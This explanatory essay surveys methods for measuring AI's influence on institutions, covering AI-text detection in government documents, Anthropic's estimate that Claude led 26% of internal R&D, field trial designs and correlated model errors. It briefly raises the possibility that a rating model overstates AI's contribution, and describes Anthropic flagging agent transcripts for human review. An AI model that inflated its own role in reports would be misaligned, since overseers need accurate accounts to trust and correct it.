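Researchers without access to logs can look for signs of AI in published documents. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) piloted this approach on 3,068 documents from four American and six Chinese government-connected sources. They compared documents from 2021, before chatbots were widely available, with documents from 2024 to April 2026. Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, classified each document passage by passage and scored the whole document from 0 (no AI text) to 1 (all AI text).

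Scores were close to zero in 2021 and rose from 2024. By 2026 the average was 0.07 for the Chinese sources and 0.05 for the American ones, a difference well within the margin of error. Four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI writing. These are some of the highest scores:

| Source | Documents from 2026 | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's internet regulator (CAC) | 100 | 0.13 | 0.07 to 0.19 |
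| China's science ministry | 42 | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.21 |
| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 35 | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.17 |
| News from DARPA, a US defence research agency | 13 | 0.08 | 0.00 to 0.20 |

The study found no sign of AI in releases from the White House science office or in documents about AI from the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The result for the science office means little, since it had only five documents from 2026, compared with 86 from the Federal Register.

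Atkinson and O'Bryan conclude that signs of AI in the American documents are concentrated in publications that come after policy work, while those in the Chinese documents are closer to policymaking. The conclusion about China is doubtful because the sample mixed the CAC's rules with news and commentary. One 2026 document that the detector scored as entirely AI-written is a commentary praising rules that eleven departments had already issued. AI could have written that commentary without helping to write the rules.

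The averages also don't show how AI was used. A score of 0.10 could mean that AI wrote a tenth of every document, or all of one document in ten.

The low scores from 2021 show that the detector rarely mistook older official prose for AI text in either language, but not how much AI text it missed. Detectors can fail when people paraphrase the AI's wording, and Atkinson and O'Bryan acknowledge that independent tests of Pangram in Chinese are limited. Pangram's maker also helped fund the study. The researchers recommend treating a change in scores as a reason to look more closely at a source, for example through interviews or procurement records, and not as proof by itself.

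Another method estimates how much of a whole collection is AI text without judging any single document. Atkinson and O'Bryan cite a 2024 study in which Liang and colleagues used it on peer reviews for AI conferences and found that AI had probably written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text.

An invented example with a single marker shows the arithmetic. Suppose that a certain phrase appears in 2% of the sentences officials write and in 12% of the sentences AI writes. In this year's documents it appears in 4%. If a is the share of sentences that AI wrote, then

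0.04 = 0.12a + 0.02(1 − a)

a = (0.04 − 0.02) ÷ (0.12 − 0.02) = 0.20

AI therefore wrote about 20% of the sentences. With 1,000 sentences, chance alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 32%. With 10,000 sentences, the interval narrows to 16% to 24%, though it may be somewhat wider because sentences from the same document resemble one another.

Analyzing more sentences would not correct an error in either starting rate. If officials have picked up the phrase from reading AI text and now use it in 3% of their own sentences, the estimate falls to 11%. If a newer model uses it in only 7% of its sentences, the estimate rises to 40%. Liang and colleagues' method uses many words at once, which reduces the effect of chance, but it still depends on knowing how often people and models use those words. An institution could measure the human rate in its own documents from before 2022, and the AI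 rate by asking current models to draft the same kinds of documents. It would have to measure the AI rate again whenever staff changed models.

Even a good estimate for the collection is a poor basis for accusing an individual of using AI. In this example, 2.4% of all sentences were written by AI and contain the phrase, and 1.6% were written by humans and contain it, so an official whose sentence contains the phrase would have a 40% chance of having written it without AI.

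### Anthropic's estimate of work led by Claude

Firms keep far more detailed records of their work than they publish, and a few have begun to measure AI's part in that work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, covers how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of this research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

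IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, describes how Anthropic reached the 26% figure in its title. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then researched how the company carries out each kind of task and how much AI takes part. A separate Claude rated the result on a scale from 0 to 5 proposed by the research group Epoch AI. At level 5, AI works without human involvement. At level 4, it does most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervise. None of the work reached level 5, but AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of it.

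Taking tasks from real records is better than asking staff how much they use AI, because people forget and may want to look productive. But one instance of Claude gathered the evidence and another rated it, and the second is not an independent judge because it probably shares many of the first one's errors. If an engineer settled the approach in a conversation at lunch, the first would find no record of it, and the second would rate the task as if the AI had chosen the approach. Models also tend to favour AI in their recommendations, so they may overrate its contribution, though nobody has shown that they did so here.

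Small rating errors can change the total noticeably. Suppose, as an invented example, that Claude really led 20% of the work, and that the rater missed a tenth of those tasks and wrongly counted a tenth of the others. The measured share would be

0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.26

which is exactly the published figure. But the same errors would have given about 10% in February even if Claude had led nothing then, and Anthropic reported less than 1%. If it used the same method in both months, the rater can't have made that many false attributions in February. It might have made more in August, when many more tasks were probably near the line between collaborating and leading. The large increase is therefore easier to believe than the exact level of 26%.

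Anthropic could test the level by having people rate a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions by AI agents, and its monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. Human reviewers see about 50 of those. With this much material, models will have to do most of the rating in firms like Anthropic, which makes the human-rated sample more important. Anthropic also plans to have outside evaluators monitor these measures.

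The 26% figure would not measure strategic influence even if it were accurate. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects that the fraction of work done by AI leaves out how AI changes which work a company does. Suppose a research manager chooses a project and Claude runs a hundred experiments for it. Claude led nearly all of the work but did not set its direction. If Claude instead persuades the manager in two sentences to drop the project, it changes the company's plans while leading almost none of the work.

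Anthropic recognises the distinction. According to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, the company cautioned that Claude had not yet shown the research taste to choose the most important problems. The company also replayed work sessions from just before a researcher took a wrong turn. Claude Mythos Preview chose a better next step in 64% of them, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.5. Because the researcher went wrong in every session, the result does not show that the model generally chooses better than researchers. A replay of randomly chosen decisions would be more informative, and a council could run one on its old files.

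### Ideas that leave no trace

The amount of AI text in a document can be a poor guide to AI's influence on its content. In Spell's early sessions, ChatGPT mostly changed the wording of emails whose content was his. Atkinson and O'Bryan used language models to help draft their own paper and state that all its substantive claims are theirs. A detector might therefore flag passages that contain no AI ideas.

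The opposite error, missing AI's influence, is more serious. If a minister proposes a chatbot's idea at a meeting and a civil servant writes the paper afterwards, the idea will appear in the minutes as the minister's and a detector will find nothing. Omissions leave even less evidence. If the chief of staff in the invented city had typed out the memo by hand, it would still have left out mould, even though a person had written every sentence.

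Interviews can identify some ideas that came from AI if researchers hold them within days of the decision, while people still remember where a suggestion came from. Asking about one specific proposal works better than asking "Did AI influence you?", which invites a defensive answer. Researchers can also give the model the same documents many times. If it almost always suggests the idea and no earlier document contains it, AI is a plausible source, though a competent official could have thought of it too. A mistake that appears in both the model's output and the proposal is stronger evidence, because an official who thought of an inspection fee independently would be unlikely to choose the same wrong amount.

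### Access to official chat records

Georgia's open-records act is favourable to this kind of research. According to RCFP, an American press-freedom organisation, the act requires officials to interpret it broadly and creates a strong presumption in favour of releasing records without delay. But a right to see records is of little use if the institution does not hold them. The city of Kingsland depended on one official to export its ChatGPT records because they were in his free account.

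Officials can also dispute whether a chat is an official record, as Germany's digital ministry in effect did with its minister's chats. Other refusals may be justified, because a log can contain legal advice or a resident's personal details. A government could remove those parts and release the rest, but that would be a lot of work for nearly two thousand sessions.

Some officials publish their chats voluntarily. Council member Benefield of Lago Vista, Texas, posted both a prompt and ChatGPT's answer on a city forum, in *Procedures for Personnel Interaction*. He had uploaded the city's policy on contact between council members and staff, a colleague's proposed revision and the city charter, and asked whether the old policy complied with the charter and whether the new one would fix any problems. Readers can see that he framed the matter as one of legal compliance, and they could ask another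 model the same question. But a published chat doesn't show whether the official tried other prompts first and chose the answer he liked.

Selective disclosure is a larger problem with companies, which public-records laws mostly do not cover. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as depending almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. In November 2026, METR had access to confidential material for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Auditors of government chat logs could publish a similar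 table so that readers know what kinds of records are missing.

Official lists of AI uses have gaps as well. American federal agencies must publish inventories, but Atkinson and O'Bryan note that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and that audits have found the other agencies' lists incomplete. Published text can supplement such lists, as the signs of AI in *Military Review* show, although an army journal's essays are very different from military plans.

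Institutions would do better to give staff official AI accounts and keep the prompts and answers for as long as they keep drafts. An independent auditor could then examine a random sample in confidence and publish only the totals, such as how many provisions first appeared in AI output that nobody had requested. Publishing every chat would give outsiders more information at first, but officials would probably start asking their half-formed questions on their own phones to keep them private.

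## Measuring the effect inside working institutions over time

Logs can show that a council adopted a model's idea, but not what the council would have done without it. The most reliable way to find out is to randomly assign some institutions to use AI and compare their decisions with those of the rest. Such experiments are rare. According to the OECD's *Generative AI experimentation in government*, a working paper on official guidelines, few governments systematically measure the performance or impact of generative AI at all.

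Evaluators can choose among four designs:

| Design | What chance decides | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Which offices get the AI | Many similar offices, none of which has it yet |
| Staggered introduction | When each office gets it | Every office will get it eventually |
| Random encouragement | Which offices get an invitation or training | Staff can already use AI freely |
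| Parallel planning | Who joins which team | A single institution |

### Random assignment of offices

If half of the offices get the AI by lottery, the two halves will be alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured. If they later differ by more than chance would explain, the AI probably caused the difference.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, describes an experiment with small firms in Kenya. In 2023 the researchers gave 322 randomly chosen entrepreneurs a GPT-4 business adviser that answered questions over WhatsApp. Another 318 received a business guide as a PDF instead. The researchers surveyed both groups three times before the adviser became available and four times afterwards.

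Otis and colleagues found that the AI adviser had no clear average effect on revenue and profit. But they estimate that it made firms that started below the median do nearly 10% worse, while those above it may have done over 15% better. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice. The difference seems to come from which advice they followed, since the weaker firms turned more to generic measures such as discounts and advertising.

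The researchers also compared the text of the advice with what the entrepreneurs later wrote about changes to their businesses, to connect the advice to their decisions. After adjusting for the wording of the question, they found that a word in the advice was 2.8 percentage points more likely to appear in those descriptions.

The Kenyan result shows why averages can mislead. If a model led half of all councils to spend more on buses and the other half to spend more on housing, its average effect on the bus budget could be zero. Evaluators should therefore choose a few subgroups in advance and check whether AI makes the results vary more.

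*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a much larger trial in Pakistan, which randomly divided 1,559 trial judges, about half of the country's total, into three groups. The first group got JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani law, and training in how to use it. The second got JudgeGPT and only a general course on technology and law, and the third got the general course alone. The JudgeGPT training raised use of the assistant fourfold.

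Court statistics combine the work of many judges, which makes the effect of one tool hard to detect. The researchers compared districts by how many of their judges had received both JudgeGPT and the specific training. In a district with a typical number of such judges, courts resolved about 1,848 more cases a year than they would have with none, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, and the researchers found little change in gender or religious bias in the judges' writing.

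This trial measured much more than time saved, but its main measures cover how much work the courts produce and how good it is. Courts would also resolve more cases if they used AI to clear the easiest ones first. To measure strategic influence, a similar trial would have to record which kinds of cases judges took up first and which side won. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that in about a fifth of requests judges asked JudgeGPT to evaluate decisions or draft reasoning on its own, so it could have affected their rulings.

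### How many councils a trial needs

An invented example shows how large a trial has to be. Suppose that 30 councils use an AI model and 30 do not, that each deals with 40 agenda items in a year, and that housing normally takes up 20% of the items. Each group then has 1,200 items, but they are not 1,200 separate pieces of evidence, because a council with a housing crisis discusses housing again and again. Statisticians express this resemblance as the intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 if items from the same council are no more alike than items from different ones. If ρ is 0.05 and each council has m items, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

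design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 39 × 0.05 = 2.95

The 1,200 items are therefore worth only about 1,200 ÷ 2.95 ≈ 407 independent ones. The smallest shift that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% level, is about

2.8 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 407) ≈ 0.08

or 8 percentage points. The AI would have to cut housing from 20% of the agenda to about 12%.

Collecting more items from the same councils hardly helps. Even with unlimited items, the smallest detectable shift would be about 6.5 points, because each group would still have only 30 councils. To detect a shift of 2 points, the evaluator would need about 460 councils per group, or 920 in all, whereas Denmark has 98. Adjusting for each council's agenda in the previous year could reduce the number to about 250 per group if the differences between councils are permanent, but that is still far more than most countries could supply.

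Suppose the true shift is 2 points and the evaluator runs the trial with 30 councils per group anyway. The trial has about an 11% chance of a statistically significant result, and any estimate that reaches significance must be at least 5.5 points, nearly three times the true shift. The most likely outcome is a report of "no significant effect", which officials could easily misread as proof that the AI has no influence. The evaluator should therefore report the whole range of shifts that the data allow.

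Detecting slow effects takes long studies as well as large samples. If the AI moves the agenda by 2 points a year and 80% of each year's total carries over, as in the earlier budget example, the shift does not reach 8 points until the eighth year. By then the councils would have used many different models. Small trials can still detect large effects, such as a problem disappearing from most plans. Evaluators in different countries could also agree on the same measures in advance and combine their results.

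These limits affect what researchers can measure in a trial now under way in Sri Lanka. *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use in Sri Lanka's Economic Policymaking* (De Silva et al., 2026) describes a plan to give officials who draft policy papers an AI platform for finding evidence, from September 2026 to September 2027. In August the team raised the number of officials from 60 to 94, according to the AEA RCT Registry (2026), where economists register trials before running them. Even with 94 officials, the trial can reliably detect only fairly large effects, of at least 0.58 standard deviations.

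The team also dropped its plan to examine how officials use evidence in actual policy documents. The remaining outcomes are officials' attitudes, their reported practice and their use of the platform. The trial could therefore show that officials like the tool and use it often, but not whether it changed a policy.

### Staggered introduction and random dates

Managers are often unwilling to deny half of their offices a useful tool. In a staggered introduction, every office gets the tool, and a lottery decides only the order. This need not delay the rollout much, because few institutions can train everyone at once. In the Pakistani trial, according to its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, the researchers added 580 judges in a second lottery in October 2024 and trained them in batches.

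Trials inside working institutions lose their comparison group once everyone gets the AI. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a 17-day trial with 647 customer service workers at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. The company gave the AI to all its workers the day after the trial ended. The trial produced 680,676 chats, which is plenty for studying customer service, but an annual plan would not have changed in 17 days.

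A longer trial can also mislead if every council has the AI by the end. Suppose half of the councils start one year before the rest, with the same yearly shift of 2 points and 80% of the accumulated shift carried over each year. In the early group's fifth year, its agenda has moved by 6.7 points and the late group's by 5.9. The difference is only 0.8 points, although AI has moved both agendas by about 6 points or more. To avoid this, some councils would have to wait several years for the AI.

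In *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) used random dates in another way, to measure how much news outlets affect what Americans discuss. A story can reach the whole country, so no group could serve as an unexposed comparison, and they chose pairs of consecutive weeks instead. For each pair, two to five outlets prepared articles on a subject within one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, and a coin flip decided which week they would publish.

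The 48 participating outlets were mostly small, yet King and colleagues found that the articles increased Twitter discussion of the whole policy area by about 63% of a normal day's volume, or 13,166 extra posts over the week. The estimate is uncertain because each experiment was so expensive that the researchers stopped as soon as their result was statistically significant. Their rough interval runs from about zero to twice the estimate. They did not measure what Congress took up.

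Each coin flip could affect millions of people but counted as one observation, as would a coin flip for a ministry with 10,000 staff. The researchers could use neighbouring weeks because the effect faded quickly, with views of the articles falling by about 96% between the first day and the sixth. A council that used AI in alternate months could not rely on this, since officials who learned in January to see late buses as a congestion problem would still see them that way in February. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) prove in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that randomising single decisions gives a biased result if people's decisions steadily improve or worsen as they use a tool more.

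### Random encouragement

An evaluator cannot stop officials from using chatbots on free accounts, as the city manager of Kingsland used one. But the evaluator can offer training or an invitation to randomly chosen offices and measure the effect of the extra use that results.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) used this design with 1,818 Brazilian municipalities. At a 2016 convention for newly elected mayors, the researchers invited 881 of the mayors to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. The other 937 were not invited. Of the invited mayors, 37.9% came. Surveyors who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later to ask whether they sent reminders.

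The effect of attending is the difference that the invitation made, divided by the increase in attendance it caused:

effect of attending = difference in use of reminders ÷ difference in attendance

Hjort and colleagues estimate that attending the session raised the use of reminders by 10.3 percentage points. Among uninvited municipalities, 31.7% used them anyway. This implies that being invited raised use by only about 4 points. The 95% interval for the effect of attending runs from roughly 0 to 21 points, so the evidence is not strong. Still, it suggests that less than an hour of advice can change what a government does more than a year later, at least when the policy is cheap, easy and uncontroversial.

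This design needs more offices when take-up is low. If 37.9% of offices respond to an invitation, the evaluator needs about 1 ÷ 0.379² ≈ 7 times as many offices as in a trial where everyone complies. The result also applies only to offices that use AI because of the invitation, so it does not cover an enthusiast like Kingsland's manager, who would have used it anyway.

The calculation assumes that the invitation affects decisions only by getting people to attend. Hjort and colleagues later emailed a summary to invited mayors who had not attended, and some may have read it. Training people to use AI could violate the assumption more seriously, because a day spent discussing plans might change an office's priorities even if nobody used the AI afterwards. The Pakistani trial addressed this by giving every group a course.

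In the Brazilian study, Hjort and colleagues also asked about electronic procurement, which the session should not have affected, and found no difference. AI evaluators could run a similar check using an agenda item that the law requires every year. Hjort and colleagues could not rule out that the letters had displaced another effective policy. Such displacement is a side issue in a study of tax reminders but central to strategic influence, so evaluators should measure the whole agenda, not just the topic they expect to grow.

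Companies can respond to encouragement too. In *Mapping AI into Production*, researchers studied 515 fast-growing start-ups and told a random group of them how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. The informed group found 44% more uses for AI than the rest, mostly in product development and strategy, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. It also sought 39.5% less outside investment, while its demand for labour did not change. This makes the study one of the few trials to measure a strategic decision, in this case how much capital to seek. But the result combines the effect of AI with the effect of learning from other companies' examples.

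### Parallel planning

An institution that cannot join a larger trial can run its own comparison. In this proposed design, it randomly divides its planners into teams, gives each team the same documents, and lets only one team use AI. The teams work on the institution's real plan, unlike in an experiment with a fictional city. The institution can also directly observe how the teams' framing and options differ.

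Two teams would differ even without AI, so the institution needs at least two teams that do not use it. Suppose each team lists 20 priorities, and the AI team shares 12 of them with each of the others. If the two teams without AI also share only 12 with each other, there is no sign that the AI made a difference. If they share 18, the AI is a much more likely explanation for the AI team's different priorities, though one year's plan would still be weak evidence.

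Using three teams takes a lot of staff time. A less demanding method is for staff to write the plan as usual while an evaluator has the AI write another from the same documents and keeps it sealed. Wang and Baiocchi recommend recording a tool's advice even when nobody sees it. *Better Together* (2025) describes a similar recruitment trial. An AI interviewed all applicants, but only randomly chosen recruiters saw the report on the interview. The managers who later interviewed the applicants did not know about the experiment. For a council, the sealed plan would show where the AI would have disagreed with the staff, but not whether the staff would have followed its advice.

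If the councillors see both plans, they can use the second to correct the first. That may be the best way to run the city, but it would no longer show what happens when they see only the AI's plan.

### Spillover between offices

All of these comparisons assume that the AI doesn't affect offices that lack it. This is rarely true of departments in the same city, because they compete for money. Suppose that only the transport department has the AI and uses it to win $1 million from the housing department. The gap between the two budgets grows by $2 million, so an evaluator who compared them would report twice the amount that moved. Assigning the AI to whole cities is safer than assigning it to individual departments.

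Cities also copy one another, as Kingsland did with DeKalb County's proposal. An idea that starts with an AI in one council could therefore spread to a neighbour that does not use the AI, which would make the AI's influence look smaller than it is. The evaluator can check for this by comparing councils close to an AI user with similar ones further away. Some spillover should count as part of the AI's effect, because advice also spreads between people within an institution. Hjort and colleagues found that tax officials' beliefs became more accurate even though only their mayors were invited to the session.

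Otis and colleagues limited spillover by having the adviser answer only people on an approved list. Their participants also came from all over Kenya, so few were likely to compete with one another. They warn that their results may not hold once AI is widespread, for example because firms that receive the same advice may start to compete more on price.

### Model updates, elections and secrecy

Wang and Baiocchi's method assumes that the tool stays the same throughout the trial, but commercial models change. If a contract froze one version for five years, the trial would test a model that nobody else was still using. It is more practical to define the treatment as access to whatever model the institution would normally have, and to record the date of every update. If some randomly chosen offices switch to a new version three months late, the evaluator can also estimate the update's effect.

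When offices adopt an AI model at staggered times, the effects of model updates are easy to confuse with the effects of staff experience. Offices that start later also start with a newer model, so they may do better because the model has improved or worse because their staff are less used to it.

King and colleagues avoided weeks with predictable events, such as a presidential speech on the policy they were studying, and relied on the coin flip to balance surprises. As a result, their findings apply mainly to quiet weeks. An evaluator of AI should include some election periods, because newly elected councillors need briefing and AI might influence them more than it influences experienced ones. The evaluator can pair councils of similar size that hold elections on the same date and flip a coin to decide which gets the AI. A national event then affects both groups, and any difference in how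 the councils with AI react to it is part of the AI's influence.

Secrecy is harder to design around. The news outlets considered their page views trade secrets, and King and colleagues got access only after building trust and promising to publish only totals. A ministry could have its own staff code the drafts and release only the counts, with an outside auditor checking a sample. The plan should be public in advance, because otherwise the ministry could quietly drop an unwelcome result. The Sri Lanka team dropped the policy documents, and outsiders know this only because the registry keeps earlier versions.

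Institutions that agree to take part may also be unusual. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) notes that firms willing to randomise teams or offices tend to be large and well resourced, because such trials are expensive. It proposes simulating employees with AI to narrow the options before running a trial. Using this approach to study strategic influence would be risky, since a simulated planner running on a model similar to the AI under test might overlook the same problems.

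### Learning or dependence

Taking the AI away can show whether staff have learned from it or come to depend on it. Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some people always have the tool, some never do, and the rest either gain or lose it at different times. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice they reviewed, only 51 dealt with how repeated use changes people.

Suppose that independent experts list the main problems in each council's documents, and evaluators check how many of them the council's plan identifies. In the third year of an invented trial, the results are:

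| Council's access to the AI | Problems identified |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 50% |
| Has it for the first time this year | 62% |
| Has had it every year | 56% |
| Had it until last year | 41% |

The AI immediately raises the share of problems that staff identify from 50% to 62%, a gain of 12 points. Repeated use then lowers the share to 56%, which leaves an overall benefit of 6 points. Wang and Baiocchi call the difference between staff who lose the AI and staff who never had it the skilling effect. Here it is −9 points, because staff who lose the AI identify only 41% of the problems, compared with 50% for staff who never had it. If the staff who lost the AI had identified 57%, they would have learned something that they could use without it.

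The decline with repeated use could mean that staff had stopped checking the AI's advice or that they had started ignoring it. The two problems need opposite remedies. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to distinguish them, and usage records would also help. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a chatbot that made benefits caseworkers 40% more accurate on average, but the evaluators noted that use tended to decline over time.

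Priorities are harder to interpret than skills. If a council still puts buses first after losing access to the AI, its staff may have learned that priority from the AI, or they may be working from last year's plan. An evaluator can test which is true by giving the staff documents from an unfamiliar city, for which they have no old plan. If they again treat late buses as a congestion problem and overlook the vacant drivers' posts, they have probably absorbed the model's framing.

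Most of the experimental evidence on learning comes from students. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) surveys randomised studies that gave some students AI and then tested everyone without it. In one study, unrestricted AI tutoring raised exam results by 0.34 standard deviations, so using AI does not always make people worse at working without it. This result may not apply to officials, who may use AI only to finish a memo by a deadline and not to learn.

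Withdrawing the AI from whole councils would also make the comparison groups smaller. Dividing the 60 councils in the earlier example among four groups leaves 15 in each, which raises the smallest detectable shift in the agenda from about 8 points to 11. A half-day exercise without AI would be cheaper and would not put a real city's plan at risk. Evaluators should repeat it after a few months without the tool, because a poor first result may only mean that staff are out of practice. They also need to make sure nobody is using a chatbot on their phone.

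## Measuring whether institutions that use the same models become alike

A study of one institution can show that AI changed its plan, but not whether the same model is moving a hundred other institutions towards the same plan. Convergence, in which institutions become more alike in their priorities or choices, can do harm even when each plan looks sensible. For example, tenants in a city that overlooks mould can point to a neighbouring city that did not, unless every city overlooks it.

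### How shared errors add up

Suppose that 100 invented cities each forecast how many bus drivers they will need and train that many. Each forecast has an error with a standard deviation of 10 drivers. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel out, because spare drivers in one city can fill vacancies in another. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, they cancel less. For n cities, each with a standard deviation of σ,

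standard deviation of the average error = σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n)

With ρ = 0, this is 10 ÷ √100 = 1. With ρ = 0.3, it is 10 × √(30.7 ÷ 100) ≈ 5.5, so the national shortage or surplus would typically be about 550 drivers instead of 100. Adding cities barely lowers the result, because it never falls below σ√ρ, which is also about 5.5 here. The errors of a hundred cities with this correlation cancel no better than those of about three independent cities.

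AI may also make each forecast more accurate. If it halved each city's error from 10 drivers to 5, every city would have a good reason to use it, but the average error would have a standard deviation of 2.8, still above the original 1. To get back to 1, the AI would have to cut each city's error to about 1.8 drivers.

The calculation matters most where errors can offset one another. Badly placed bus lanes in different cities do not, so shared error leaves their expected number unchanged but makes it more likely that many cities get them at once. Planners' errors would be correlated even without AI, since planners read the same textbooks and hire the same consultants. An evaluator therefore needs to know how much AI raises or lowers that correlation.

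### The monoculture model

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models firms that compete to hire from the same pool of candidates. It shows that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse even if the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

In an invented example of their model, two firms each want to hire one of three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0. Each firm can use its own recruiter, who ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, or an AI that does so 60% of the time. The recruiters judge independently, but the AI gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest candidate on its list who is still available. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

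| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the AI | 63.8 | 61.8 |

(These values assume the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. The accuracy parameter is 2 for the recruiters and about 2.17 for the AI.)

Each firm does better with the AI whatever its rival does, so both use it. They average 61.8, compared with 62.1 if both had kept their recruiters. The firm that chooses first gains about 2.1 from the AI's greater accuracy, but the firm that chooses second loses about 2.7. The second firm gets the AI's second choice, worth 50 on average, whereas an independent recruiter would have found someone worth 52.7.

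Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that in the Mallows model, some algorithm slightly better than the recruiters always has this effect, whatever the candidates are worth. The loss can be small. It is about 4% in one of their examples, and in another, with three firms, each firm's average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. A much more accurate algorithm benefits everyone, and under a different standard model of ranking, sharing an algorithm does no harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there.

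The model also applies to companies that want to buy the same start-up, or cities that want to attract the same factory, but not to two councils that both neglect mould, because they aren't competing to deal with it. For most government priorities, the shared-error calculation is more relevant.

### How alike the models are

Early evidence that AI makes people's work more alike came from creative writing. As *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) recounts, Doshi and Hauser found in 2024 that AI-assisted stories were rated more creative but resembled one another more than unassisted stories. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, pooled six comparisons covering 1,017 people and found that AI help reduced the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations. But *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), which extended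 the story experiment with plots from ten AI personas, suggests that the loss may come from giving everyone the same set-up rather than from AI itself.

Using models from different vendors may not add much variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers to each open-ended request from each of 25 models. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average, whereas all 50 would have come from one model if every model had its own distinctive answers.

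Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that the number would be about 22 if it made no difference which model answered, so eight is closer to what distinct models would produce than to what interchangeable ones would. They criticise the original study's main threshold, a similarity score of 0.8, because between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas exceeded it simply because both answers responded to the same request. The original study's pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so a smaller effect remains.

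The original study also had no human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but suspected that AI had written most of them. Wenger and Kenett, cited in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), provide better evidence. They found that models' answers to standard creativity tests resembled one another much more than people's answers did.

Models from different providers may be becoming more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average distance between rival providers' answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 when the models were asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, but only from about 0.34 to 0.32 on a broader set of requests. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which covers 105 models, reports that answers generally became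 more conformist from one release to the next, but that the newest Claude models moved away from the consensus again.

Similar mistakes matter more than similar answers, since two good advisers should often agree. Kim, Garg and colleagues therefore looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025). With three wrong choices per question, two models guessing at random would pick the same wrong answer 33% of the time. Across 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time on average. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

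Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted jobs, and measured each model's error as the difference from a human rating. The errors of two typical models had a correlation of about 0.65. In the bus driver example, that would raise the standard deviation of the average error to about 8.1. However, the method probably exaggerates the correlation, because any quirk in the human rating affects both models' errors in the same way. Real institutions also give their models different documents and edit the results, so 0.65 is a poor estimate for a hundred cities. The finding still weakens the assumption that institutions can protect themselves by buying from rival vendors, though those vendors' models can differ noticeably in how they read a policy.

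### What happens to finished work

Similar suggestions do not have to lead to similar decisions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examined 61,565 programs submitted to 285 competitions on Kaggle, a data-science contest website. It shows how strongly defaults can converge in one small choice, the arbitrary starting number that many programs need for their random steps. Programmers have long favoured 42 as a joke from a novel, and the share using it rose from about 42% when ChatGPT appeared to 91.9% in May 2026.

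Burtch then measured the code itself and the problem-solving approach separately. The code became more alike, but the approaches showed no significant convergence over time. However, contests with more signs of AI use had slightly more similar approaches.

Burtch's explanation is that people told the AI which approach to take and left the details to it, so the details converged while the approaches stayed varied. If this also holds for institutions, a chief of staff who chooses the priorities and has AI write them up will produce a plan with its own content but similar wording to everyone else's. One who asks the AI what the priorities should be is more likely to get the same priorities as everyone else. Kaggle also rewards people for beating their rivals with a better approach, whereas a council gains little by being different.

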